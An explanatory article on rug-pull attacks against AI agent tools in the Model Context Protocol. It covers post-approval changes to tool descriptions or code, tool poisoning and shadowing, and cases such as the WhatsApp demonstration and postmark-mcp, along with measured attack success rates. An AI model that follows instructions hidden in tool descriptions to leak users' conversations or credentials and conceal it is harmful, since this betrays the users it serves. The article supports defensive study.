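# Rug-pull attacks on AI tools: how a trusted tool's description changes and where the extra data goes

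## What an AI tool is and what approving it means

In a rug-pull attack, a user or the user's employer first approves an AI tool that works as its provider promised. Later, the provider, or someone who has taken over the provider's account, rewrites the description that the AI model reads to learn how to use the tool. The tool keeps its name and still does its job, but more data now passes through it than the user agreed to.

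An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling on other software. Each function the model can call, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database, is a tool. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, calls it the de facto standard. In MCP, the client is the part of the AI application that connects to tools, and the server is the program that offers them. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) warns readers not to picture a server as a machine somewhere on the internet, since most MCP servers at the time were programs that users installed on their own computers. Others run on the provider's machines and serve many customers at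 once.

### One tool call, step by step

The notes tool, an invented example, summarises meeting notes. The client first asks the tool's server for a list of tools. The server returns a definition for each one, containing a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also allows a display title, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The notes tool's description might be one line about producing a short summary of a meeting. Its schema might have two parameters, the date of the meeting and a line on what the summary should contain.

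The application then combines the definitions from all connected servers into one registry for the model, according to the Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview (2026). The definitions enter the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next words. The context also contains the user's request and what other providers have written about their own tools.

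Suppose the user asks what the team decided on Tuesday. The model chooses the notes tool based on its description and writes the arguments, here Tuesday's date and a request for the decisions. The client sends the tool's name and those arguments to the server, which runs its code and returns a result. The application adds the result to the conversation. The model reads it and either answers the user or uses it in a call to another tool.

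The arguments carry data out to the server, and the result brings data back into the conversation. The call includes the tool's name, the arguments and some details about the client and the protocol version, but nothing that identifies which wording of the description the model had read.

### Why a description works as an instruction

An agent's model uses a tool's description to decide when to call the tool and what to put in the arguments, so editing the description can change what the agent does. In ordinary software, a programmer reads a function's documentation and writes code that calls the function, and that code behaves the same way even if someone later edits the documentation.

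Honest providers use a tool's description to inform the model's decisions. The specification's guidance for a tool that creates a shopping basket, for instance, is to put the basket's expiry time in the description so the model can consider it before creating one. A dishonest provider uses the same field to influence the model. Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not validate this free text, and that the input schema has room for more of it because each parameter can have its own description.

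Microsoft's incident-response team concludes in a June post (Microsoft, 2026) that changing a tool's description is equivalent to changing the agent's instructions. The team recommends reviewing such changes as rigorously as edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Shen and colleagues go further and write that models treat text in these fields as system-level instructions. That claim is too strong as a general rule, because the protocol lets each application decide how to present definitions to its model, and models differ in how readily they follow them.

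Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model acts on them as though they came from the user. It works because language models follow instructions they find in content. They cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, according to a March post on tool annotations by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026).

### Poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing

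Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's definition. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term with the example of a tool for adding two numbers, whose description contained instructions for the model to read private files and send their contents in an extra parameter. The term refers to what the text contains, so it applies whether the provider adds such instructions before the user approves the tool or a year later.

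A "rug pull" is a harmful change made to a tool after its approval, under the same name. The change is often a poisoned description, but it can also be in the tool's code. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, describes a hypothetical wallpaper tool whose provider keeps the name and version number and changes only the code on the server. The tool then starts searching the user's documents for financial keywords and uploading what it finds, even though the model has received no new instructions.

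In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses a different tool, perhaps one from a provider the user has good reason to trust. In Invariant Labs' test, the description of a bogus addition tool led the coding agent Cursor to send all the user's emails to the attacker through a legitimate email tool. The shared registry makes this possible because the model reads every provider's text together. The attacker's own tool never has to run.

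If a hidden instruction to collect passwords had been in the notes tool's description from the first day, the attack would be poisoning alone. Adding a line after approval that tells the model to ask for the source passages behind each summary is a rug pull carried out through poisoning. If the new line were about the user's calendar tool instead, the attack would also be shadowing. Invariant Labs later combined all three in a demonstration against a WhatsApp server.

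Papers use these terms inconsistently. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for impersonation, where a malicious tool copies the name and description of a trusted one. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) applies the term to names and descriptions that make an agent prefer the wrong tool. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes planted instructions from changes after approval, but it uses "shadowing" to mean registering a tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or with a similar description, to intercept its calls. Success rates for "tool poisoning" in different papers may therefore measure quite different things.

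The term "rug pull" comes from cryptocurrency fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two California Men Charged in Largest NFT Scheme Prosecuted to Date* describes a scheme in which the creator of a nonfungible token (NFT) or other digital asset raises money from investors and then abruptly abandons the project. Prosecutors accused the two men of defrauding investors of more than $22 million this way. Invariant Labs, a company that works on the security of AI agents, applied the term to MCP in its notice of 1 April 2025. Within days, Cross's *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security* repeated it, explaining it as "silent redefinition", and Willison quoted Cross on 9 April. In a Hacker News thread with the same title as Cross's article, lbeurerkellner, who co-wrote the notice, pointed out that the Invariant team had described the scenario first.

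The metaphor fits only in part. Investors find out when a cryptocurrency promoter vanishes with their money, but a tool must keep working after a rug pull if the attack is to last. In the same notice, Invariant Labs drew a closer comparison with package indexes such as PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers download code. Someone can publish a harmless package there and add harmful code later.

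### Who can make the change

The most obvious attacker is a provider who planned the change from the start. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* describes tools that behave properly at first to gain trust and a place in critical workflows. In the wallpaper example of Bhatt and colleagues, the attacker may equally be an outsider who has broken into the provider's server, so *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* is too narrow in naming only the developer as the attacker for changes after approval. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that a concealed change can also come from the maintainers of packages and extensions or from a compromised distribution service. Someone who steals the provider's publishing account can issue an update that looks like any other.

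Projects also change hands. Whoever buys one acquires its name and, in effect, the approvals that users gave to the previous owner.

A maintainer can also widen what a tool shares without meaning any harm. Suppose users of the notes tool complain that they cannot check its summaries, and the maintainer rewords the description so that the tool returns the source passages as well. The change is useful, but if a team's notes include salary figures, it also sends those figures somewhere new. The figures are then widened output, which is data that the model or the tool passes on after a change and would not have passed on under the approved description. The maintainer's wording may be identical to an attacker's, and it exposes the salary figures just as much.

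None of these people needs control of the model, the client or the user's machine, because the agent supplies the access. In a Microsoft scenario, a finance team's agent follows a changed description and sends invoice records to an outside server. The team had approved the tool, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call went to a server already on the permitted list. Microsoft adds that an attacker can influence agents in this way without directly involving a user, a prompt or a credential. That is true only on the victim's side, since a thief must still steal the provider's credentials. The attack also works only if the client picks up the new definition, the model follows it, and the agent can reach something worth taking.

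### What approval covers

A user who approves the notes tool probably believes they are allowing it to summarise meetings and do nothing else. MCP's consent principles encourage that belief. Under Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), applications must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what each tool does before authorising it. However, according to the same document, MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level.

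The software usually records only a small part of the bargain. For a server on the user's own machine, approval may mean agreeing to an installation command. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal would require clients to show that command in full and ask before running it, which protects against a hostile installer. But the user makes that decision before the server has sent any tool descriptions. Shen and colleagues observe that trust in a server rests purely on its web address or its path on the local disk, neither of which changes when the provider edits a description. According to Bhatt and colleagues, approval of an individual tool is often tied to its name or lasts for one session, and clients do not typically recheck the complete definition before each use. The MCP maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions.

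Some clients ask the user for approval again at every call. This helps only if the user can see what the model is about to send. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor's confirmation window did not show the full input, so the stolen key was not visible. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, note that people sometimes let agents call several tools automatically, without checking definitions, inputs or outputs.

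Annotations do not solve this problem. A provider can use them to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside its own environment. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can send false ones. Even an accurate label would not help here, because none of the four describes how much data a tool returns. The notes tool is still read-only when it returns the source passages along with the summary.

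*ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks against MCP agents, says that tool definitions can change on the server after approval and that the client has no built-in way to detect the change or alert anyone. The protocol does have a notice for changes to the tool list, but the server sends it, and the client usually responds by fetching the new list, with no requirement to ask the user again.

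A client could tie approval to the exact text the user accepted by storing a fingerprint of the definition and comparing later versions with it. Invariant Labs recommended this in its original notice. The user's approval would then cover the wording, but still not the code behind it. The wallpaper tool would pass the comparison because its provider never changed the definition.

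## How a tool changes after approval

After a user approves a tool, the client records the approval so that it doesn't have to prompt the user each time. Depending on the product, the record may hold the tool's name, an entry in a configuration file, a version number or the exact text of the definition. The record's contents determine which later changes will make the client prompt the user again.

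Approving a tool by name gives its provider the most freedom to change it later. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), MCP ties the user's consent to the name, so a server can keep the name and change everything else. Phones, by contrast, prompt their owners for permission again when an app update declares new capabilities.

A configuration entry gives the client either a server's web address or a command that starts a program on the user's computer. A client that compares the whole entry each time can detect a new address or command, but not a change in what the server sends once it is running, including the tool descriptions.

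A version number is reliable only if whoever assigns it changes it when the code changes. On a package index such as npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, a published version normally stays fixed, so a user who asks for the same version gets the same code. But the operator of a remote server can change the code without changing the version number. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, points out that the public catalogue of these servers keeps no versions of tool definitions. The catalogue therefore can't show that a description has been reworded.

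Approval tied to the exact text is the strictest of these, though the code can still change.

### A new description at the next launch

A client requests a list of tools from a server when it connects, and the server can return a different response each time. A server on the user's machine usually starts and stops with the application, so restarting the application is enough to load a new description. The user still sees the same server and tool names.

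Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on an agent connected to two servers. One was an ordinary WhatsApp server that let the agent read and send the user's messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

At the first launch, the fact tool's description was one harmless line, and the user approved the tool on that basis. At the second launch, the server sent a much longer description under the same name. It now contained instructions for how the model should use the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. The model was to send each message to the attacker's phone number, add the real recipient and the user's recent chats to the text, and not mention this. The false explanation in the description was that the number was a relay that needed the chats to confirm the user's identity.

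The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, the model followed these directions, and the chats went out through the user's own WhatsApp account. Invariant Labs notes that isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the server only had to supply a description.

The user could still have stopped the attack, because both Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each tool call. But the request was for the WhatsApp tool, which the user had good reason to trust. The dialog showed a bare phone number as the recipient and a message that seemed to be only "Hi". The stolen chats were on the same line, pushed out of view by a long run of spaces, and no scrollbar was visible. A careful user could have checked the number against their contacts, but few people would do that for a one-word greeting.

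This was a demonstration that targeted no real user. Invariant Labs reports that the theft was easy but gives no success rate. The model could leak only chats already in its context, which were there because the agent had listed the user's conversations earlier. Someone who opened a new session just to send a message would have exposed less.

The delay also makes the attack hard to trace. A server can send the hostile text only for a few hours or to certain users, so an investigator who connects later may see the harmless description.

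Two days after the first post, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the victim's contacts after reading it. This attack was harder, and the instructions from the first experiment did not work until the researchers adapted them. They suspect that models give less weight to what a tool returns than to tool descriptions. If so, an attacker has more influence over the model by taking over an approved tool's description than by sending a message.

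### A change during a session

A server can also change its tools while the agent is connected. Under the November 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025), a server that has declared support for the list-changed notification should send one when its list of tools changes. The notification doesn't include details of the change, so the client has to request the list again and, to identify the changes, compare it with the old one.

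The July 2026 specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) made this notification opt-in. The client opens a long-lived stream and specifies which kinds of change to report, and the server must not send any others. The opt-in stream was part of a wider redesign in which, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement, each request is self-contained and tool lists include hints about how long a client may cache them.

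Many honest servers use the feature that lets them change tools mid-session, so a reviewer cannot treat it as a warning sign. Once a developer registers a tool, the official TypeScript software kit advertises that the server's tool list may change, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*. In an example from Model Context Protocol's Python documentation, the model calls a tool that switches on a reporting function. The server then adds a second tool and notifies the client, which requests the list again and finds the new tool.

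Clients handle the notification differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetches the updated list when the notification arrives, without the user having to reconnect, according to Anthropic's documentation. Cursor's command-line program ignored the notification until the session restarted, according to a user's feature request on the company's forum, *MCP*. That delay annoys honest developers who want their new tools to appear, but it also holds back an attacker's changes until the next launch.

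An attacker can time the change by counting tool calls. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security found in August 2026. The campaign's server offered two working tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After a client had made three tool calls, the server returned different descriptions, which contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search.

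The server counted calls separately for each client, so a reviewer who tried the tools once or twice would have seen only harmless text. Reading the code would have been more useful, because the hostile instructions were in the server's public source from the start.

Unlike the WhatsApp demonstration, this was a real attempt. Someone using a single GitHub account proposed adding the server to other people's projects 23 times in 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, four were still open and no project had merged any of them through GitHub. The report identifies no victims.

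### New code behind the same description

A package update reaches the user when they reinstall the server or when the command that starts it fetches a newer version. Set-up instructions often name a package without a version number, so the user can get new code without asking for it. If the tool's definition stays the same, the model and the user see nothing new.

The npm package postmark-mcp, which sends email through the commercial service Postmark, worked as promised until version 1.0.16. Koi, a security company, reported in September 2025 that this version added one line of code that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every outgoing email. The server's code added the address after the model had made its call, so it would not have appeared among the arguments that a user might check in a confirmation dialog.

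Koi's report focuses on a developer with a real name and a good reputation who suddenly betrayed his users. It also says the package was an imitation, built from code in Postmark's public repository. Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Users who thought they were approving Postmark's tool had therefore trusted the wrong provider before the package changed.

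ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The good behaviour lasted two days, much less than the months of trust that Koi warns about.

This case did reach users, but the number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the developer's server. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643, but npm's download counts include repeat installations and automated copying. Postmark said the package stole users' emails but did not name anyone affected.

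The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch. Copies already installed kept running, so Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

#### A new command in Cursor

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report for the security company Check Point, describes a flaw in Cursor that let attackers replace the command that starts a server. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

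Teams that use Cursor can keep their MCP settings in a file inside a shared project. When someone opened the project, Cursor asked them to approve each new entry once, then remembered the entry's name and did not check its command again. Researchers added an entry with a harmless command, waited for the approval, and then replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the victim's machine. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt every time the victim opened the project.

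Cursor itself ran the command, so the attack did not need to mislead a language model. To edit the file, an attacker needed either permission to change a shared project the victim was using or the ability to write files on the victim's computer, according to MITRE's official record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). The attacker could be a malicious colleague or someone who had stolen a colleague's password.

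The record rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in a note it added on 4 August 2025, and Tenable, another security company, says no one exploited the flaw before disclosure. The affected product was widely used, but the only known attack using the flaw is the researchers' own.

Cursor released a fix on 29 July 2025, 13 days after Charikov and colleagues reported the problem. In their tests of the fix, any edit to the entry, even an added space, brought up the approval prompt. This protects the command and its arguments, but a server started by an unchanged command can still send a new tool description.

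### Remote servers and new addresses

With a remote server, the user has nothing to install or update. The provider can change the code at any time, and the user may first notice when the same request returns a different answer.

*ProbeID* (2026), a paper on verifying tools by comparing their answers over time, found that packages and remote services change differently. When a package changed, it did so once and then stayed the same, because nobody reinstalled it. Some remote services gave constant results, and others fluctuated within a range. One, a recommendation tool from Amazon's cloud business, moved steadily further from its original answers. This drift may only reflect new data, but a single check after installation would have missed it. The paper treats such divergence as a reason to test the tool again, and uses a separate threshold to decide whether to refuse it.

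A provider can also move a server to a different address. *Same Name, Different Server* reports that 4.2% of the servers with more than one version in the catalogue had moved to a new host under the same identifier, and that the catalogue had no way to notify existing clients of the move. Many such moves are probably changes of hosting company, but Shen and colleagues list redirection to an attacker's server as one form of rug pull. A client that follows the new address will send its requests to the new host whether or not the move is malicious.

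If a new owner moved the notes tool this way, the team's requests would go to a machine that nobody on the team had considered when they approved the tool. The census recommends treating a change of host as a breaking release that requires the user to consent again.

### Tools that a web page registers

WebMCP, a newer protocol, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent visiting the page. Scripts register the tools while the page is open, so the list can change during a visit. Many sites also load scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, and any script on the page can alter the tools.

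Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what happens when an attacker controls one of those scripts. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, from searching a knowledge base to checking out a shopping cart. In one version, the script removed a legitimate tool and registered its own under the same name, and the attack succeeded in 94% of runs on average. In another version, the script claimed the name before the page could register the real tool, and every run succeeded. The second version is not strictly a rug pull, because the agent never had the genuine tool.

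In both attacks, the substitute tool usually broke the user's task at the first step. Agents completed only 17% or 18% of tasks, which a user might well notice.

Adding a new tool was less reliable but harder to spot. The script described the extra tool as a required step in the user's task. This attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average, ranging from 38% for Claude to 78% for GPT-5.4, and the agents still completed 81% of the original tasks. A false read-only label on the extra tool also worked by itself. With a neutral description and no label, the models never called the tool, but with the label alone they called it in 87% of runs.

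Timing also mattered. In a separate test, swapping one tool for another succeeded every time if the script acted before the agent started, and failed every time after the agent had fetched the tool list. Lee and colleagues describe the deadline as the agent's first tool call, but their results show it was earlier, since swaps made between fetching the list and the first call failed. The persuasive description had no cut-off, but its success rate fell from 82% at the start of a task to 28% just before the final action.

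The researchers built the pages and the attacks themselves. In their test environment, calling the malicious tool automatically sent task data to the attacker, so the success rates measure how often the models chose the tool. On a real site, the amount of data lost would depend on what the agent passed to the tool.

### Reported incidents and harm

Microsoft published a realistic finance scenario on 30 June 2026 in which a developer updates a tool that checks vendors' bank details. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same. The new description contains an instruction, mixed in with what looks like formatting advice, for the agent to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to each request, supposedly for fraud checks. The server then returns a plausible validation result, and the analyst sees a normal answer.

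Microsoft calls the second stage of the attack "silent re-trust". If the organisation's settings do not require approval for a changed description, the new text takes effect without a review. In the scenario, nobody had done a separate security review of the server.

It is unclear how much of this has happened to real companies. Microsoft writes that attackers used techniques like this in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents, but it gives no numbers and withholds details of any affected organisation. The post is better evidence that attackers have tried the method than that any particular finance team lost its invoices.

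The best-documented thefts involve changed code. Besides postmark-mcp, Fogel mentions a package Koi examined later that began as a working command tool before a malicious update added backdoors. These reports include no case of a named organisation losing data because a provider reworded an approved tool's description. This is weak evidence that no such loss has happened because, as Microsoft warns, default settings may raise no alert.

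### Which clients ask again

Most clients do not appear to ask the user for approval again when a tool's definition changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a paper on updates that give an agent more authority, tested this with tools whose input schemas began to accept values that the approved version rejected. As of 30 September 2026, none of the six clients and software kits whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again.

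The official TypeScript and Python kits sent the wider call. An application built on them can add its own check, but only if its developer thinks of it. The paper tested a change to the schema, not to the description, but a client that silently accepts a wider schema seems unlikely to stop at a reworded description.

*SchemaCaps* could not determine what happens to a tool's permission in Claude Desktop or Cursor when the tool's definition changes. Claude Desktop's documentation describes approval for each tool, and Cursor's describes a list of permitted tools identified by name, but neither explains the effect of such a change.

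Before Claude Code uses a server listed in a project's shared settings file, it asks the user to approve the server's entry in that file. Anthropic's instructions on tool updates describe how the program fetches a new list of tools during a session but do not mention asking for approval again. When Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, it cannot show the initial prompt, so it loads the project's servers unless someone has blocked them in advance.

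ChatGPT, by contrast, keeps a reviewed snapshot of each published app's tools, according to a reply on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread, *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez had asked why a small rewording had not appeared. To change a description, the developer must create a new version and submit it for review. Reinstalling the app has no effect.

Organisations can also connect their own servers to ChatGPT. An administrator can then refresh the tool list from the workspace settings, according to OpenAI's help page. A reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification* adds that ChatGPT does not prompt users to update or alert administrators when an app needs review. The old description stays in force until someone acts, which inconveniences developers but stops an attacker from quickly slipping in new text. OpenAI's reviewers or the organisation's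 administrators decide on the new wording, and the end user has no say in it.

The snapshot covers only the tool list. Calls still go to the developer's live server, according to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. The notes tool could therefore keep its reviewed description in ChatGPT while new code on its server returned the source passages along with each summary.

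Some clients never ask the user for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source programs that run MCP tools, and 32 had no approval step by default, even for tools that the researchers judged destructive. Of the 25 finished applications among them, 16 had none. A server can also request confirmation, but when the researchers paired destructive tools with the programs that had no approval step, the server asked the user in only 3.3% of cases.

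## How a reworded description widens what the model hands over

Once a client has loaded a reworded tool description, the model reads the new text before it chooses its next call. The model can then put more data into the tool's arguments, the tool can return more data to the model's context, or the model can repeat more of that context in its answer to the user or in a call to a different tool.

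Each path sends data to different recipients. Extra arguments go to the provider of the reworded tool, so a hostile provider has the most to gain from this path. A larger result carries data that the provider's server could already access to the people and systems that can see the conversation. If the model repeats data in an answer or in a call to another tool, the data goes to whoever reads that answer or runs that tool.

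### One request to two versions of the notes tool

In its first description, the notes tool offers a three-sentence summary of a meeting. In the second, it also offers the source passages behind the summary, "for traceability". The tool's name and input schema stay the same. The schema has one parameter for the date and another for a line on what the summary should contain.

Suppose the team agreed on Tuesday to hire a second designer, and the notes record the salary range and the manager who objected to it. A user asks the agent what the team decided.

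| Field | First description | Second description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argument: date | Tuesday's date | Tuesday's date |
| Argument: contents | The decisions | The decisions, with source passages |
| Result: summary | Three sentences | The same three sentences |
| Result: passages | None | The original notes behind each sentence, including the salary range |
| Result: speakers | None | Who said what, including the manager's objection |
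| Answer to the user | The decisions | The decisions, perhaps with quotations |

The result has new fields for the passages and the speakers' names. The second argument existed before, but it now contains a request the user never made. If the model leaves the passages out of its answer, the user sees the same reply as before and can't tell that the salary range is now in the conversation.

Rewording the description alone is enough only if the server's code can already return passages when the model requests them. A patient attacker could build in that ability from the start and leave it out of the first description. A maintainer adding a legitimate feature would normally change the code and the description together.

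If the user then asks the agent to email the decisions to a contractor, the model may also paste the passages into the message. If a later description calls for background with every request, the model may fill the second argument with text from the user's mailbox or calendar, which the notes tool had never handled.

### More in the arguments

A provider can use a tool's description to obtain data that the tool's own code cannot reach. A remote server receives only what the model sends with each call, while the model's context also holds the user's messages and other tools' results.

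An attack that changes only the tool's code, such as *ETUDE* in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), cannot collect this extra data on a remote server, because the new code would receive only the arguments that the old code received. If the tool runs on the user's own computer, the new code might be able to read files directly.

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (April 2025) demonstrates how much data a description can draw into a tool call's arguments. The security company wrote a tool that posed as a spelling and compliance checker. In the tool's description, it instructed the model to watch for a common polite phrase and, when the phrase appeared, to send the tool the entire conversation, including other tools' output, even if the user had not asked for a spelling check.

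An attacker could choose a more selective trigger, such as a number formatted like a bank account number, so that the tool stays inactive until the conversation contains something worth stealing. Trail of Bits adds that a tool left installed could collect weeks or months of conversations. The post gives no success rate. The description was also long and insistent enough that anyone who read it would probably have been suspicious.

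In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of leak using tool descriptions with calmer wording. The descriptions presented the information they sought as something the tool needed to work correctly, without openly ordering the model to disclose it. The researchers tested them with simulated users, each of whom had a request, an earlier conversation and a set of ordinary tools. They recorded how often the agent called the malicious tool and how much of the user's information it included in the call's arguments.

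With GPT-5.1, the agent called the history-collecting tool for 67% of users. When it did, the arguments it passed matched the conversation history with an average score of 0.91, where 1 is a word-for-word copy. For a tool that collected the user's current request, the figures were 71% and 0.95. Another version collected the names of the user's other tools, which can reveal where someone works or what they do. The agent called it for 85% of users and handed over 84% of the names on average.

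Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was fooled less often, picking the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases. In those 22 cases, the arguments still reproduced most of the targeted text, with a score of 0.77.

The *ContextLeak* tools were malicious from installation, so none of these runs was a rug pull. After a rug pull, the amount of data copied per call is a more useful figure than the selection rate, because the user already relies on the tool and the agent has an ordinary reason to call it. But a rug-pull attacker also has to make the new wording fit the job that users know the tool for, a constraint that Jia and colleagues did not face.

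Four automatic detectors, including one built specifically for MCP, missed between 97% and 100% of the *ContextLeak* descriptions. The original Llama-3-8B called the request-collecting tool for 43% of users. Of three versions trained to resist injected instructions, two called it for only 8% and 10% of users, but the third still called it for 42%.

Jia and colleagues attribute the two improvements mainly to weaker tool use, because the same models also wrote poorer arguments when calling harmless tools. However, the original model chose the correct harmless tool only 18% of the time, so the test gives little evidence of how much the same training would harm a capable model's tool use.

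### More in the result

The model has little chance to prevent a tool from returning too much. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this as one of 25 attacks on nine models. The only part of the agent they changed was the model, and they ran each attack 15 times per model (three runs in each of five scenarios).

In the test where a server returned more data than the task required, the attack succeeded in 92.6% of runs on average. The success rate was lowest against Gemini 3.1, at 73.3%, and was 100% against five models. This is unsurprising because the extra data is already in a model's context by the time the model reads the result. The model can still decline to use or repeat that data, but only a check between the tool and the model could remove it beforehand.

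In the notes tool example, the second description changes what the model writes in an existing parameter. The closest test in *COPEX* used descriptions that redirect or modify the user's parameters, and these attacks succeeded in 43.0% of runs on average. Success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 100% for Gemini 3.1. A provider who relies on wording alone to obtain the source passages would therefore succeed with only some users, depending on which model they run.

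### More in the answer or in a call to another tool

Rewording one tool's description can also move data through another tool that has not changed, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Matsuoka concludes that controls would have to cover each data flow from one tool to another, because the servers share a model that can carry data between them.

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) measured how often one tool's description steers a model's calls to other tools. They tested ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Five came from developers who advertise training for tool use, and five were general-purpose. In 50 cases, the researchers put hostile instructions in the description of a tool that never ran, and counted an attack as successful only if the model called a different, legitimate tool with the arguments the attacker wanted.

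They compared this with 24 cases in which the instructions arrived in a tool's output:

| Models | Instructions in a description | Instructions in an output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for tool use | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| General-purpose | 46.0% | 16.7% |

Nine of the ten models followed descriptions more often than outputs; Gemma 3 27B was the exception. This agrees with what Invariant Labs suspected after its second WhatsApp experiment.

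The size of the gap is less certain than the paper's title implies. Syed and Yasaei used identical wording when they compared the user's message with the tool's text, but the description cases and output cases are separate sets that differ in size and style of attack. Some of the output cases used crude markers that imitate a system instruction, which models may have learned to ignore. A fairer comparison would move each of the 50 description texts into an output and rerun it.

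In their other tests, the models gave tool text less weight than system-level instructions, contrary to Shen and colleagues' claim that models treat the two equally. Across all the attacks, the models followed about 41% of hostile instructions placed in a tool's description or output. When the researchers moved the same instructions to the system message, the rate rose to 49.7% for the models trained for tool use and 56.5% for the general-purpose ones. When the instructions were in the user's message, with the same tools available, the rates were 52.5% and 77.7%.

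A reworded description can also work when the model cannot call the tool it describes. When the researchers showed the poisoned description as plain catalogue text for an unavailable tool, about a quarter of the attacks still worked. Without any hostile text, the models never made the malicious call.

*COPEX* tests a related attack, in which a poisoned description leads the model to call unnecessary tools before the one it needs. The attack succeeded in 51.9% of runs on average. Unnecessary calls can bring data into the context that the task doesn't require, though they don't always leak it.

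*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested five defences, one at a time, against attacks on GPT-4o that used one tool's description to influence the use of other tools. The defences stopped some of the attacks, but the attacks' success rate stayed relatively high. The agent still completed most of the tasks that users had set, so a user may see nothing wrong.

Extra material in the agent's answer is a bigger problem when people other than the user read it, as can happen when the agent writes tickets, reports and messages. If the user asks for a summary to post in a company-wide channel, a model that quotes its sources because of the second description could publish the salary range there.

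### A few added words

The edits that produce these effects can be very short. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues used edits that averaged 3.2, 6.8 and 11.5 tokens in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (December 2025, later revised). A token is a word or part of a word, so even the longest average is about one clause. Adding "source passages for traceability" to the notes tool's description would be an edit of similar length.

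The researchers built their own tools, modelled on office software. Some tools searched the web and retrieved documents, others sent email and wrote calendar entries, and the rest ran system commands and read files. Each tool had a harmless description and an altered one, with the same code and behaviour under both. For example, the search tool's harmless description covered public data, and the altered version added a preference for detailed information about users. To illustrate a rug pull, the paper describes a notification tool whose description is later changed to say that it logs user data, supposedly for verification.

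The block rate is the share of unsafe calls that the system prevented. For rug pulls, it was 0.73 for GPT-5.3, 0.64 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.59 for LLaMA-3.5, so between 27% and 41% of the unsafe calls went through, depending on the model.

These figures are best treated as rough. An earlier version of the paper gives the same three rates but names the first model as GPT-4, so it is unclear which OpenAI model the 0.73 belongs to. It is also unclear which model "LLaMA-3.5" refers to, because Meta's public releases went from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. Finally, a block rate of 0.59 implies that 41% of calls were unsafe, but the revised abstract gives 36% as the highest rate without the proposed defences.

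#### Is the rug-pull test different from poisoning?

For the model, the rug-pull condition seems to be the same as ordinary poisoning. In each trial, the researchers gave the model one request and one set of tool descriptions, and the model selected a tool. It had not seen the approved wording before the new wording, so it could not notice a change and could judge only whether the current text looked suspicious.

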